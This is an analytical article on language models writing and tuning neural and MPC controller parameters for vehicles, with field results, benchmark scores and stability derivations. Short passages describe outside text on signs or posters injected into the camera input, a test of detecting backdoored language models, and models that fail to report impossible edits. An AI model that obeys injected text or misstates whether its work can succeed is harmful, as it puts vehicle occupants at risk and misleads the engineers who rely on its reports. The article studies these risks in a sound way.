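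Starting from zero, both models wrote the same kind of controller, with 53 non-zero weights in Astra's case and 50 in Fable's. Engineers call the structure a cascade. In simplified form it is

$$\delta_{des} = \delta_{path} - a\,e_y - b\,e_\psi, \qquad u = k\,(\delta_{des} - \delta_{ref})$$

The steering design is a standard textbook one with two loops. The outer loop computes the desired wheel angle. It starts from δ_path, the angle that the curve requires, which includes a timed preview of the next curve, and corrects it for errors in position and heading. The inner loop then moves the requested angle towards the desired angle at a rate set by k.

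In its first proposal Fable gave the inner gain as 11.46, and the weights it wrote produced 11.459. The number can be traced. A full command turns the steering by 15 degrees, or 0.262 radians, per second, and 0.262 times 11.459 is 3.00. Fable had apparently asked for the gap to close at a rate of 3 per second, which is the sort of round figure a person would choose, and converted it correctly into weights. (Both models also found a way round the limit of 10 per weight, by giving two hidden units identical weights so that the pair acted as one unit with twice the effect.)

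### One attempt, no simulation

The numbers in those four sessions had been checked in a simulator, which had already rejected up to 24 alternatives. Oksanen also ran a test much closer to the unchecked case, in which ten separate Fable agents each received the repair task without the invitation to use control theory. Each agent wrote one set of weights, with no simulation and no second try.

Two of the ten repairs removed all failures on the 512 paths. One had an average error of 12.7 cm, while the other stayed inside the 2-metre corridor but was typically half a metre off the path. The remaining eight failed on between 21 and 501 paths, and three of the ten were worse than the network they were meant to fix.

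Ten copies of one model, given the same prompt, wrote weights for steering networks that failed on anywhere from 0 to 501 of 512 paths. An engineer who knew only the model and the prompt could therefore have inferred almost nothing about whether a particular set of weights was any good.

First attempts went better when the weights started at zero. Neither Fable's nor Fable 5.2's first proposal failed on any of the unseen paths, and their average errors were 17.2 cm and 9.5 cm. Astra's failed on 14. These are single attempts, but they agree with the full sessions, where both models also did better from zero than from the trained network, possibly because a trained network is dense and hard to read, while an empty one lets the model use a familiar structure.

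Fable 5.2's first repair left failures, but after feedback from a single simulated evaluation, it wrote a second repair that completed every unseen path.

### The field run

On 12 November 2026 the networks steered the real tractor along a 2,779-metre course on a sloping field in Freising, Germany, with an operator in the cab. Software switched between eight controllers: pure pursuit, the four networks that the language models had written, and three that PPO had trained. The language models' weights were used exactly as written. The run took 51 minutes at a median speed of 0.93 m/s, and the operator never had to intervene.

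The average error (root mean square) ranged from 12.6 cm, for the starting network retrained with PPO, to 27.8 cm, for Fable's network from zero. The best of the language models' networks was Fable's repair, with an error of 19.8 cm, compared with 18.5 cm for pure pursuit.

In simulation, Fable's repair was the weakest of the four and the only one to fail a path. Its network from zero did about four times worse in the field than in simulation. Oksanen is right not to treat the field results as a ranking, since all eight controllers drifted sideways with the slope and had their largest errors at the same places. None of them contained an integrator, the usual means of removing a steady offset. Still, a good score in simulation did not predict which network would track best on real ground.

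The run shows that weights written by a language model can carry over from a simulation to a real machine, but little more. Each network's error figure comes from two lanes of 107 metres, which is under four minutes of driving. The errors were calculated from the tractor's own position estimate, so a fault in the positioning would not appear in them. The broken starting network didn't drive the tractor, so the size of the improvement on the real machine is unknown.

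The networks controlled only the steering, so the field run did not test braking. It also did not test driving in traffic or at road speed. The controller's fixed limits on steering rate and requested angle applied throughout, however bad the weights were, and at walking pace a person in the cab had time to react.

### Is a model's explanation evidence?

Each of the 25-turn proposals came with a short account of what the model had changed and why. A sound account might persuade an engineer to accept the numbers, especially when nobody has the time or tools to test them properly. The tractor study is unusually useful for checking these accounts because it measured much of what the models claimed.

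The models' statements about the numbers themselves were mostly right. The gains Fable stated for its network from zero were within 3% of the measured gains, and in the repair session most agreed to two decimals. The exception was the heading gain, which measured lower than stated after Fable, midway through that session, made part of the heading feedback depend on the tractor's position along the path ahead. Astra described its repair as a list of multipliers, and the measured gains matched all of them exactly.

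In separate tests on an earlier version of the network, both models worked out its feedback gains by hand to two or three digits. They also correctly judged whether the closed loop was stable on each of four simulated vehicles.

All ten unsimulated repairs came with the same diagnosis, that the wheels lag behind the requested angle, the request winds up, and the tractor swings from side to side. This diagnosis fits everything that Oksanen measured, but eight of the ten repairs still left failures.

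An observation counts as evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Here that ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{correct diagnosis} \mid \text{repair works})}{P(\text{correct diagnosis} \mid \text{repair fails})} = \frac{2/2}{8/8} = 1$$

So reading all ten explanations would not have helped an engineer tell which two networks to load. Ten cases are few, and a wrong diagnosis would presumably have been a warning sign. But a model can diagnose the problem correctly and still change the wrong weights, or change the right ones by the wrong amounts, as happened with the other eight networks.

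A calculation on the weights did separate good repairs from bad ones. The damping ratio of each repaired loop had a rank correlation of −0.98 with the number of failed paths, so sorting the ten networks by damping would have ranked them almost perfectly by failures. The calculation doesn't rely on the model's account, but it is not sufficient by itself. Only two of the ten networks left the loop unstable, and six others failed even though their loops were stable. The calculation applies to small deviations from a straight path and ignores the limits on steering angle and speed, which a tractor two metres off its line on a tight bend has already reached.

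A model's explanation of its design is more useful when it includes a prediction that can be tested. Fable 5.2 predicted a damping ratio of about 0.8 for its network from zero, and the measured value was 0.85. Astra described its intentions in general terms and predicted no margins or damping. A specification could require such predictions in advance, so that a mismatch would show that the model had misjudged its own design. However, one correct prediction is not enough to show how reliable these predictions would be.

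Reports of how a model reached its numbers are even weaker evidence. The companies' interfaces return only summaries of the model's hidden reasoning, and the companies don't disclose how they produce them. One summary of Fable's reasoning after a bad simulation result includes the statement that an idea "was wrong in practice". The idea had been convincing enough to go into a proposal, and nothing would have corrected it without the simulator.

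### Arithmetic and familiar patterns

To investigate what enables language models to read weights, Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, and no tools. The model did the arithmetic well. In the output layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, it found a pattern that separates four outputs from the other six. In the dataset's usual order, these groups correspond to vehicles and animals.

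Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicle classes were in different positions. The model still found the split, but it got every class name wrong because it named the classes in their usual order. It also mistook a network that recognised satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. Ahmed describes the skill as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors", where priors are expectations the model learned in training. The tests used one model, mostly in single runs, and covered only reading weights, so they don't refute the MIT results.

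Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same.

For steering, the model's prior is control theory, which is a very good one. Tractors, cars and ships all obey similar equations, and the cascade is a standard way to handle a slow actuator. The prompt also labelled every input. Nobody has run the equivalent of Ahmed's renumbering on a controller, for instance by stating in the prompt that a positive wheel angle means left when on the vehicle it means right. Such a test would probably produce weights that have correct arithmetic and a coherent explanation but steer the vehicle the wrong way. Checking the stated gains against the weights would not catch the error.

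In the Turing Institute replication, Goworek and colleagues similarly concluded that a model first devises a rule, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then compiles it into weights. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote separate networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 points on both versions, while a network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either. Astra was therefore not just recalling a network from its training data. The researchers then asked two language models to translate Astra's network for the standard game into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

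The method does much worse when the task has no short rule. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits got about 50% right, against 82% for a simple comparison with the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network. Following a path from known coordinates has a short rule, which helps explain the tractor results. Steering from camera images is much more like recognising digits, so there is no reason to expect the same success.

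If the written network is a compiled formula, ordinary code seems the better choice except in two cases. In the replication, every model's Python programs scored higher than its networks, and a steering law takes only a few lines of code, which an engineer can read. Oksanen argues that editing weights is useful where a neural controller already exists and someone has to adapt it. A written network can also be a good starting point for further training. PPO raised the score of Astra's network from zero to 3.1, higher than any run that started from random noise around zero. But PPO ended up with worse results when it started from the repaired networks than from the unrepaired one.

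### Criticism of the MIT claims

The Turing group also summarises two blog posts published within days of the MIT announcement. Matthew Honnibal objected that the phrase about natively reading weights covers very different set-ups. Only three of the experiments worked from raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and the Qwen repair also involved running the model. Sean Goedecke disputed that the ability is superhuman, because a few lines of code can turn the first layer of a game-playing network into a heat map on which a person can make out Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

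Honnibal's objection has less force against the tractor study, which gave the model no tools in its 25-turn sessions and lists what the model could use in each of the other tests. Goedecke's objection applies in an altered form. A language model's ability to work out a network's feedback gains by hand is remarkable, but software computes them exactly and instantly, so a controller's designer doesn't need to rely on the model's reading.

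The same goes for asking a second language model to inspect the weights. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models, one of which they had corrupted to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked out the corrupted model in 10 of 10 runs when the corruption lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came only at the end, which is hard to tell from guessing. It did not find the keyword or describe the behaviour in any run. These models had 190 million parameters, far more than a steering network. But size seems to matter even in much smaller networks. In another study that Oksanen cites, Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse on networks of 3,457.

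### WeightBench

The widest survey so far comes from Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks on networks that range from control policies with about 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. The software locks the language model into an isolated environment and logs every time it runs the network, so that trial and error can't pass for understanding. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1:

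$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-\alpha D}\,(1 - \kappa\,u)\,\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{E}{E_{budget}}\right)$$

S⁺ is the improvement on the task, D is the damage to the network's other abilities, u is the size of the edit and E is the computation used. The constant α is set so that a 10% loss in other abilities lowers the score by a fifth, while κ and β each lower it by at most 10%. A controller needs a similar penalty for damage, since a repair that stops the vehicle swinging on bends is no use if it makes the steering worse on straight roads.

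| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing from zero | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Both models scored higher on writing tasks than on repair tasks, as was also the case with the tractor. The scores are lower bounds because the software gives 0 to any run it flags as a possible rule breach until a person reviews it. Nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs, which were 11 of 77 for Opus and 7 of 38 for GPT-6.1-sol. Many of the repair tasks involved language models, so the low repair scores are weaker evidence about a network of 253 weights than the writing scores are.

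The middle row is the most relevant to trust. Its tasks mix difficult edits with ones that are impossible because the network lacks the ability in question, and the model should refuse the impossible ones. Opus and two smaller Claude models scored about as well as random guessing. The same problem can arise when adapting a controller. For example, the tractor's network receives only its own last 0.2 seconds of commands, while the steering takes about 1.2 seconds to respond. Fable identified the mismatch and designed around it. With a slower actuator or a less suitable network, there may be no set of weights that works, and based on the evidence from Marasini and colleagues, an engineer should not rely on the language model to report this.

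## How a wrong number makes a vehicle unsafe

The tractor's network failed on a slower actuator because its corrections arrived too late. A controller with only two gains can fail in the same way, at a speed one can calculate by hand.

### Stable at 50 km/h, unstable at 70

Boyali, Mita and John (2018), in *A Tutorial On Autonomous Vehicle Steering Controller Design, Simulation and Implementation*, derive two equations for a car that drives at constant speed close to a straight path and whose tyres don't slip sideways:

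$$\dot e_y = v\,e_\psi, \qquad \dot e_\psi = \frac{v}{L}\,\delta$$

Here e_y is the distance from the path in metres, e_ψ the heading error in radians, v the speed, L the wheelbase and δ the steering angle. Suppose that L is 2.7 metres and that a language model returns these gains:

$$\delta = -(0.1\,e_y + 1.04\,e_\psi)$$

A car 1 metre off its line then gets 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees, of steering back towards it. Nothing about the numbers looks odd. Combining the three equations gives a single one for the distance from the path:

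$$\ddot e_y + \frac{1.04\,v}{2.7}\,\dot e_y + \frac{0.1\,v^2}{2.7}\,e_y = 0$$

This is the equation of a damped spring, with the standard form ë + 2ζω_n ė + ω_n² e = 0. The natural frequency ω_n sets how fast the car returns, and ζ is the damping ratio, as for the tractor. Matching the terms gives

$$\omega_n = v\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2.7}} \approx 0.192\,v, \qquad \zeta = \frac{1.04}{2\sqrt{0.1 \times 2.7}} \approx 1.00$$

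The car therefore returns without swinging, and it does so at both 5 m/s and 50 m/s because the speed cancels out of ζ. For a related steering law, *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) shows more generally that, without delay, the steering loop is stable whenever all the gains are positive. Any pair of positive gains will therefore pass a check against a model without delay, whether an engineer or a language model does the checking.

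Now let the steering respond τ seconds late. The car then steers according to where it was τ seconds ago:

$$\ddot e_y(t) + 0.385\,v\,\dot e_y(t-\tau) + 0.0370\,v^2\,e_y(t-\tau) = 0$$

On the border between stable and unstable, the car swings from side to side with constant amplitude at some frequency ω. Inserting such a swing, e_y = A e^{jωt}, gives

$$\omega^2 = (0.0370\,v^2 + 0.385\,v\,\omega\,j)\,e^{-j\omega\tau}$$

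Both sides must have the same size and the same angle. The delay factor has size 1, so the sizes give

$$\omega^4 = (0.0370\,v^2)^2 + (0.385\,v\,\omega)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \omega \approx 0.3964\,v$$

The left side of the border equation is a positive real number, so the angle of the delay, ωτ, has to cancel the angle of the bracket:

$$\omega\tau = \arctan\frac{0.385 \times 0.3964}{0.0370} \approx 1.333 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau_{max} = \frac{1.333}{0.3964\,v} \approx \frac{3.36}{v}$$

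The steering loop becomes unstable if the car travels more than 3.36 metres before its steering responds. If this delay, called the dead time, is 0.2 seconds, the car reaches that limit at 16.8 m/s, or about 60 km/h.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the same equation gives a swing that doubles about every second, so 5 cm becomes 20 cm in two seconds. A 20 cm swing at that frequency requires a sideways acceleration of about 10 m/s², which is roughly the most that dry tyres can provide. If the swing grows further, the tyres slide and the equation no longer applies. The front wheels turn only about 4 degrees each way in a 20 cm swing, so a 30-degree cap on the steering angle would not take effect before the tyres slide.

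A dead time of 0.2 seconds is realistic. Festl and Stolz (2025), in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, report a total delay of up to a few hundred milliseconds from sensors, communication and mechanics. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) uses 0.2 seconds to imitate a human driver.

The same calculation for two other pairs of gains shows how little the damping ratio reveals:

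| Gain on lateral error | Gain on heading error | Damping ratio without delay | Distance to remove 95% of an offset, without delay | Unstable above, with 0.2 s of dead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 49 m | 34 m/s (121 km/h) |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 25 m | 17 m/s (60 km/h) |
| 0.4 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 12 m | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |

The pair in the bottom row looks best on paper and in a slow test because it brings the car back to its line in the shortest distance. Festl and Stolz found the same trade-off when they simulated three steering laws at 1 m/s. A dead time of 0.4 seconds made all three oscillate around the path. The faster a law was tuned to return the vehicle to the path, the more the delay disturbed it. Driving slowly therefore doesn't prevent oscillation if the gains are high enough.

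The 60 km/h limit comes from the simplified model. Boyali and colleagues recommend its no-slip equations only for low speeds, and a real car's limit would differ. If the steering also lagged gradually after the dead time, the limit would generally be lower.

Delay can also destabilize real vehicles. In *Drifting in the Future* (2026), actuator delays caused growing oscillations in a car following a path while drifting, both in simulation and on the real car. The oscillations stopped when the designers added a predictor, which gives the controller an estimate of the vehicle's state at the moment the command will take effect. For ordinary lane keeping at 30 m/s, *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) compared two supervising programs with different assumptions about the delay and found that ignoring the delay can lead to unsafe situations.

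The other common remedy is to let the gains change with speed, as Boyali and colleagues do for speeds from 1 to 15 m/s. Either remedy requires knowing the delay or the speed range. If the prompt mentions neither, a language model has to guess them and will probably give the textbook answer for a car without delay.

### Speed and braking

The speed loop has a simpler limit. Suppose the controller requests an acceleration of k times the speed error, and the car delivers exactly that acceleration τ seconds later:

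$$\dot v(t) = -k\,\big(v(t-\tau) - v_{ref}\big)$$

Inserting a swing of constant amplitude gives jω = −k e^{−jωτ}. The sizes match when ω = k, and the angles match when ωτ = π/2. The loop is therefore stable only if

$$k\,\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

With half a second of dead time, k must stay below about 3.1 per second. Above that value, the car alternates between braking too hard and accelerating too hard, with growing force. Below it, the speed still overshoots its target if kτ exceeds about 0.37, but the overshoot dies out.

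A gain can also be too low. If the target speed drops to zero, the car in this model travels a distance of v/k before it stops. From 15 m/s, that is 30 metres with k at 0.5 and 150 metres with k at 0.1. With the lower gain, the loop is further from instability, but the car would hit an obstacle 100 metres ahead, so a proof of stability alone would not rule out a collision.

The rule applies to a loop that holds a speed. A loop that holds a gap to the vehicle ahead needs its own calculation because it has one more step between the brakes and the quantity it controls. Steering also has this extra step.

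### Switching between two stable sets

When a language model changes the parameters online, each set may be stable and the sequence can still be unstable.

In the steering example without any delay, suppose a gentle set of gains and a firm set both have a heading gain of 0.2. The lateral gain is 0.1 in the gentle set and 0.4 in the firm set. The car swings from side to side with either set, but the swings die out. Each swing to one side is 54% as large as the previous swing to the other side with the gentle set, and 74% as large with the firm set.

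Now suppose the controller uses the firm set while the car is returning to the path and the gentle set while it is moving away. The firm set steers the car back hard, so it crosses the path at a steep angle. The gentle set is then too weak to stop the car before it is farther from the path than when it started. Each swing is 30% larger than the last, so an initial offset of 10 cm grows to 37 cm after five crossings.

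This switching follows a reasonable-sounding rule, which is to steer firmly when the car is far from its line and gently when it is back on it. But a rule that always picks the best mode for the moment can still destabilise the loop if it switches too often. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents that change a controller while it runs.

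The switches here are timed to do the most harm, and switches at random moments would do less. The vehicle's speed also matters. At 10 m/s, the switches would have to come 0.4 to 0.7 seconds apart, faster than any of the language models above could respond. At 1 m/s, they would have to come 4 to 7 seconds apart, which is about how often the online systems revised their numbers.

The standard remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is how long the controller must keep a parameter set before switching again. Each switch can enlarge the swing, but only by a limited factor, and a long enough wait lets the swing shrink by more than that. In the example, it is enough to wait for one full swing, which takes 33 metres of driving with the gentle set and 16 metres with the firm one. Every pair of switches then leaves the swing at less than a third of its previous size. At 1 m/s, though, the controller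 would have to keep the gentle set for 33 seconds.

The general condition compares the two effects:

$$\tau_{dwell} > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - \beta\,\bar\tau}$$

The number ν is the largest factor by which a switch can raise a measure of the error, γ is the rate at which the error shrinks between switches, and βτ̄ is the amount by which delay reduces that rate. Eslami and Yu tested this on a generic system with two stable modes, not a vehicle. Their estimates of ν = 2.2 and γ = 0.609 give a minimum dwell time of 1.3 seconds. In simulation, the stability boundary was at about 1.2 or 1.35 seconds (the paper gives both figures). With their β of 2.5, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the minimum to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. Above 0.24 seconds of delay, the condition can't guarantee stability for any dwell time.

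The idea is well established. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits it to Morse and Hespanha. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a sufficient dwell time always exists for a list of stable linear systems. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) applies a minimum dwell time to the speed control of self-driving cars, and *A Communication Security Game on Switched Systems for Autonomous Vehicle Platoons* (2021) calculates one for vehicles in a convoy.

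All these results assume a known list of stable sets. If a language model may write any number, there is no such list, so nobody can calculate ν or γ in advance. If the new set is unstable, a minimum dwell time makes matters worse by keeping it in place.

### Errors in the numbers themselves

The gains in the steering example would have been sensible in a different situation, but a language model can also return numbers that wouldn't be right in any.

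The simplest error is a wrong sign. If the lateral gain in the steering example were −0.1, the car would steer away from its path, and its distance from the path would double every 8.7 metres at any speed. The evidence on how well models handle signs comes from reading weights. Oksanen asked two models in which direction each weight of a steering network affects stability. Of the 248 answers scored for each model, GPT-6 Astra got all of them right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 227 right. Each model also misjudged 7 of 96 signs when asked how the inputs affect the network's hidden units. These are good scores for work without tools, but one wrong sign in the wrong place is enough to make a vehicle unsafe.

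Wrong units are harder to see because the number itself is correct. A gain of 1.04 suits a heading error in radians. If the software supplies the error in degrees, the same gain acts 57 times as strongly. The loop is still stable in the model without delay, since the gain is positive, but with 0.2 seconds of dead time it becomes unstable above 0.36 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. In the speed loop, a gain of 1 per second and a dead time of 0.5 seconds give a product of 0.5, well below the stability limit of 1.57. If the speed is in km/h instead of m/s, the product rises to 1.8 and the loop becomes unstable.

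Software can usually detect malformed output. In Oksanen's four sessions, 7 of 100 turns ended without a valid proposal. In one, the model's reasoning used up the space for its answer, and in another, the software wrongly rejected an acceptable proposal. The controller's response matters more. Keeping the last valid set of gains is reasonable if that set still suits the road. Applying only the readable part of an answer is dangerous. Suppose a car is using the gains in the top row of the table above and receives only the lateral gain from the bottom row. The mixed pair becomes unstable above 6 m/s, although the two complete pairs are stable up to 34 and 8.4 m/s.

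Answers also vary from run to run, as Fable's ten unsimulated repairs did. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. The model may then give the same wrong gain each time.

### The same prompt, two models

A study from Delft University of Technology shows most clearly how much depends on the choice of model. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had language models play human drivers in a simulation. Two cars approached a point where their lanes merged, and neither had right of way. A separate copy of the same model drove each car. Once a second, each copy received the speeds, distances and recent history and returned a plan of accelerations, with no steering, for the next 4 seconds. The car carried out the first second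 of each plan.

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same prompt, and each drove 110 trials from 11 starting situations. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with pairs of people in the same situations.

| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge, collisions excluded | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |

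Gemini kept almost exactly the same average gap as the human drivers but collided nine times as often. A comparison of gaps alone would have made it look like the better imitation of a human driver. The tractor study also had large individual errors that the averages did not show.

Mohammad and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time. Without the model's own previous plan, Gemini's collision rate fell to 16.36% while o3's rose to 2.73%. Gemini's rate also fell, to 14.55%, without the instruction to behave like a human, but rose to 38.18% without the recent history. These differences are less certain than the one between the models. Each shortened prompt had only 55 trials, so Gemini's changes could be due to chance, and some of the published percentages don't fit that number (0.91% of 55 is half a collision).

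Both models date from 2025 and were imitating drivers, not tuning controllers. Mohammad and colleagues say they are not proposing a vehicle controller. The collision rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model would write a bad gain. But the study does show that a prompt that works safely with one model can fail with another. When a supplier replaces a model with a newer version, the evidence collected with the old one may no longer hold, even if the prompt is unchanged.

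### Late answers and outside text

A correct answer can become wrong before it arrives. Suppose a car travelling at 7 m/s requests new gains and receives the bottom row of the table, which is stable up to 8.4 m/s with 0.2 seconds of dead time. If the model takes 5 seconds to respond and the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² during that time, the car is travelling at 14.5 m/s when the gains take effect. In Oksanen's sessions, median response times ranged from 25 to 62 seconds, but the delay did no harm because the tractor was not waiting for the answers.

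People outside the design team can also influence the numbers through language. They can do so through a passenger's instructions, as in Baumann and colleagues' system, or through text on signs, lorries or posters in the camera image, as in Long and colleagues'. A passenger may unknowingly ask for something unsafe, a model may misread an innocent request, and someone may deliberately place text where the model will read it. A language model receives its task and the text it is supposed to interpret through the same input and can't always distinguish between them.

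Control theory offers little help here so far. Eslami and Yu include a term for the ambiguity of language instructions in their equations, but they set it to zero and leave it to future work. They also cite research on security weaknesses in vehicles that AI agents control.

### Are human engineers any better?

People also make most of these mistakes, including mixing up units and signs and overlooking delays. The controller that diverged in *Drifting in the Future*, for example, was an ordinary engineering design. None of the studies here counts how often human tuners choose a dangerous gain, so there is no basis for claiming that language models make more errors per number than people do.

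The difference lies mostly in what happens after someone has chosen the number. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes the usual human procedure for tuning the car's three controllers, which is to try some gains, watch the car and adjust them. If the car begins to swing, the person tuning it will see this and turn the gain down. Gains tuned in a car park at 30 km/h may still fail at a speed nobody tested, but this procedure will reveal a reversed sign within metres.

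Comparing a human's tested gains with a language model's untested ones would be unfair to the model, which did much better in the tractor study once it received simulation results. An engineer's untested gains would not deserve trust either. Parameters that a model writes once, before the drive, can go through the same tests as a human's. Those tests are not available when the model revises its parameters during the drive. At one revision every 5 seconds, it produces 720 parameter sets per hour, and the car drives on each of them before anyone has tried it.

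## Bounds and hard constraints

A designer can limit what a parameter set is able to do even if nobody can test it before the car drives on it. Software can limit the parameters themselves, the motion that an MPC plans with them, or the commands that reach the steering and brakes.

### A range for each number

The simplest check is to give every number a permitted range. Oksanen limited the tractor's network weights to between −10 and 10, and his software rejected a whole proposal if any weight fell outside that range. This happened once, in Fable's session from zero. The rule was a condition of the task and nobody relied on it for safety, but the sessions show that such a rule restricts little.

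Both models got around the limit on individual weights in their networks from zero by using a pair of identical hidden units. The two units always produced the same result g, and each passed it to the output through a weight of 10, so together they contributed 10g + 10g = 20g. Every number obeyed the limit, but the pair had the same effect as a single unit with a weight of 20.

The effect can be larger than it is for a pair. A network's reaction to an input is a sum over all the paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The requested wheel angle has eight paths to the output, one through each unit of the last hidden layer, and each path has two weights. If all these weights are at the limit of 10, the reaction is 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 for every 30 degrees, or about 1,500 per radian. Astra's working network steers well with a gain of 7.64 per radian,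 so the rule permits a gain 200 times as high.

Small weights are no safer than large ones. The starting network, trained for the other tractor, had weights that were all about 2 or less in magnitude, and it failed on 352 of 512 paths. Limiting the magnitude to 2.1 would have allowed that network and excluded both of the good ones that the models wrote from zero.

Limiting each gain to its own range can also allow unstable combinations in a plain feedback law with two gains. The steering table in the previous section has lateral gains from 0.025 to 0.4 and heading gains from 0.52 to 2.08, and all three of its pairs are stable up to at least 30 km/h. But using those ranges as limits would also permit a lateral gain of 0.4 with a heading gain of 0.52, the mixed pair that becomes unstable above 6 m/s.

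A range works better when it limits a single number and the designer derives its ends from the vehicle. In the speed loop with half a second of dead time, any gain between 0.3 and 0.5 per second stops the modelled car from 15 m/s within 50 metres. The speed doesn't overshoot, and the controller never requests more than 7.5 m/s² of braking. At 30 m/s, the lowest gain would give a stopping distance of 100 metres, and the highest would lead the controller to request 15 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver. The designer therefore has to specify the speed at which the range applies.

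The designer must also decide what happens to a number outside its range. Clipping it to the nearest permitted value can change the proportions between cost weights, and only those proportions matter. Suppose a language model returns a weight of 40 for staying on the line and 10 for holding the speed, and the maximum is 10. After clipping, both weights are 10, so the controller treats the two goals equally instead of using the four-to-one ratio the model proposed. Rejecting the whole set of weights avoids this.

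### Parameter sets checked in advance

A designer can let the language model choose only among complete sets of weights that have already passed a check, instead of limiting each number separately. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, built a catalogue of such sets for a Volkswagen T7 van, which they simulated on racetracks at up to 37.5 m/s. A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses a set by returning only its number in the catalogue, and a language model could do the same. In Sha and colleagues' system, GPT-3.5 already picked weights from a pool.

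Each entry consists of seven numbers: five cost weights, for errors in position, heading and speed, for jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and for steering rate, and two penalties for breaking soft constraints. To find good entries, an optimisation program started from 50 random sets and searched for another 400 rounds. It simulated the van with each set and recorded the largest distance from the ideal line and the average speed error, separately for bends and straights.

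A candidate set qualified only if it kept the van within the MPC's constraints, such as the limit on combined braking and cornering, and within a maximum distance from the line. The program rejected any set that failed this test on bends, however well it did on straights. It kept the remaining sets that no other set beat on both measures, and thinned out near-duplicates. This left 26 sets: eleven for straights, eleven for bends and four compromises.

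While the van drives, the network picks an entry every 1.6 seconds. After training, it picked straight-line entries on the straights and moved through the compromise entries to the others as the track curved. The van followed its line and speed better this way than with any single entry, including on a Las Vegas track used in neither the optimisation nor the network's training.

The most important result for safety is that the van drove about as well when an untrained network made essentially arbitrary choices from the catalogue as it did with an MPC tuned by a human expert. A bad choice from a good catalogue makes the controller somewhat less accurate, whereas a bad number made up by a language model can cause the vehicle to lose control.

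The evidence doesn't support Zarrouki and colleagues' stronger claim that even an untrained network guarantees safe performance. All of it comes from simulation, and each set qualified while the van used it continuously, not while the van switched between sets every 1.6 seconds. The untrained network also used only part of the catalogue, so many sequences remain untried, and some might be as harmful as the switching between gentle and firm steering gains described in the previous section.

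A catalogue at least makes this problem tractable, because the list of sets is known. For linear systems, *Adaptive Control* gives a test that software can run. The test assigns each set its own measure of error and looks for a waiting time between switches that meets two conditions. While a set is in use, the error by its measure must shrink at every step. After the wait, the error by the next set's measure must be smaller than the error by the old set's measure was at the start. With 26 sets there are 650 ordered pairs to check, which is little work for a computer. An MPC behaves like a linear system only near its reference and while no constraint is active, so the test doesn't cover emergencies.

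*Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019) shows that a system can respect the waiting time between switches on average. A car could therefore switch quickly when traffic requires it and compensate by switching less often at other times.

The main drawback of a catalogue is upkeep. Zarrouki and colleagues point out that changing the vehicle model inside the MPC requires new weights. A trailer or a heavy load could therefore make the whole catalogue out of date, leaving a language model with no up-to-date entry to choose.

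### How a penalty decides whether a limit holds

Two of the seven numbers in each entry set the penalty for breaking a limit. A small braking problem shows what can happen if a language model can write any value for that penalty.

A car travels at 20 m/s, and an obstacle ahead requires braking at 6 m/s². The MPC chooses the braking a that minimises

$$a^2 + \rho\,\max(0,\; 6 - a)$$

The first term measures the discomfort of braking, and the second adds a penalty of ρ for every m/s² by which braking falls short of 6 m/s². Below 6, increasing a raises the first term at a rate of 2a and lowers the second at a rate of ρ. The total is therefore smallest at a = ρ/2, up to a maximum of 6. The stopping distance is v²/(2a).

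| Penalty ρ | Braking | Distance to stop from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 m/s² | 100 m |
| 8 | 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| 10 | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 12 | 6 m/s² | 33 m |
| 100 | 6 m/s² | 33 m |

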